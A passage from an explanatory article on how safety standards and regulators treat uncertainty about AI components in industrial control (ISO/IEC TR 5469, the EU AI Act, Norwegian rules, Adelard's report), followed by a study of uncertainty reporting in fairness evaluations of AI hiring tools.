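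ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), an international technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies AI components by how they are used and by how well engineers can check the technology. The usage categories depend, for example, on whether a component makes safety decisions itself or can only affect a safety function indirectly. The gas model now affects safety indirectly, by advising the operator, but it would move to the most demanding category if the company connected it to the valves. There are three classes for how well the technology can be checked. Existing safety standards are enough for the first, the second needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for the third. As a technical report, the document contains only guidance, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can include requirements.

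Britain's nuclear regulator is still developing its approach. It published a joint paper on AI with its Canadian and American counterparts in 2024, and commissioned the report from Adelard that appeared in March 2026. Adelard advises assessors to examine the whole system before they analyse the AI component. If nobody can establish the component's reliability, Adelard looks for ways to make the surrounding system tolerate its failures. It also wants operators to understand enough to recognise the symptoms of a failing AI component.

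| Document | Status | Treatment of uncertainty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian petroleum regulations | Binding | Part of the definition of risk | Tests that represent the conditions of use |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with duties starting in stages | Users must learn the system's accuracy and the conditions that could reduce it | Representative data, tests against thresholds set beforehand, records of operation |
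| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance | Classes of technology according to how well known methods can check it | Methods chosen for the class and the use |
| Adelard's report | Advice to the British regulator | A system that can tolerate the component's failures | Analysis of the whole system, including its operators |

These approaches would lead to similar improvements on the platform, such as winter tests and separate detectors. They differ more in what should be done when the evidence remains weak. The company should be more cautious under the Norwegian regulations, whereas under Adelard's approach it should redesign the system to depend less on the model. The AI Act requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but gives no general rule for how weak evidence should affect that judgement. The Norwegian standard NORSOK Z-013 comes closest to Aven's proposal, because its 2024 edition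 includes strength-of-knowledge ratings.

### How AI researchers report uncertainty

AI researchers often don't state how uncertain their results are. Wilson and colleagues examined evaluations of whether AI hiring tools treat groups of applicants fairly. Twenty-one of the 28 sets of results gave only single figures, with no confidence interval or other sign of how much they might vary. Only four of the other seven gave this information for every result. In an initial review of the 22 studies behind these results, the researchers found none that formally described the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge.

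They also checked 21 common measures of fairness and found that only one was a probability. The others describe how severe the unfairness is. One, for example, divides the share of one group that a tool selects by the share it selects of another. Such measures are useful, but a reader also needs to know how likely each level of unfairness is.

Wilson and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment in which a language model ranked the CVs of equally qualified Black and white men. They counted a result as discriminatory if the less favoured group's selection rate was below 80 percent of the other group's, a common rule of thumb. By this standard, discrimination occurred in 55 percent of cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 54 to 57 percent. With a threshold of about 67 percent, which they derived from a test of statistical significance, it occurred in 21 percent. Reporting only the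 confidence interval would have given a false impression of precision, because the interval was less than three percentage points wide while the choice of threshold changed the result by about 35 points.

The researchers rated the knowledge behind their own result as weak, partly because the experiment left out human reviewers. They propose a one-page report card listing the activity, its consequences, their severity, both kinds of uncertainty and an overall level of risk. Nobody has yet tested whether it helps people make better decisions. The survey covers only one field, so it doesn't show how engineers report on AI in control rooms. But a company that buys an AI component from developers with similar habits will probably have to ask for the uncertainties.
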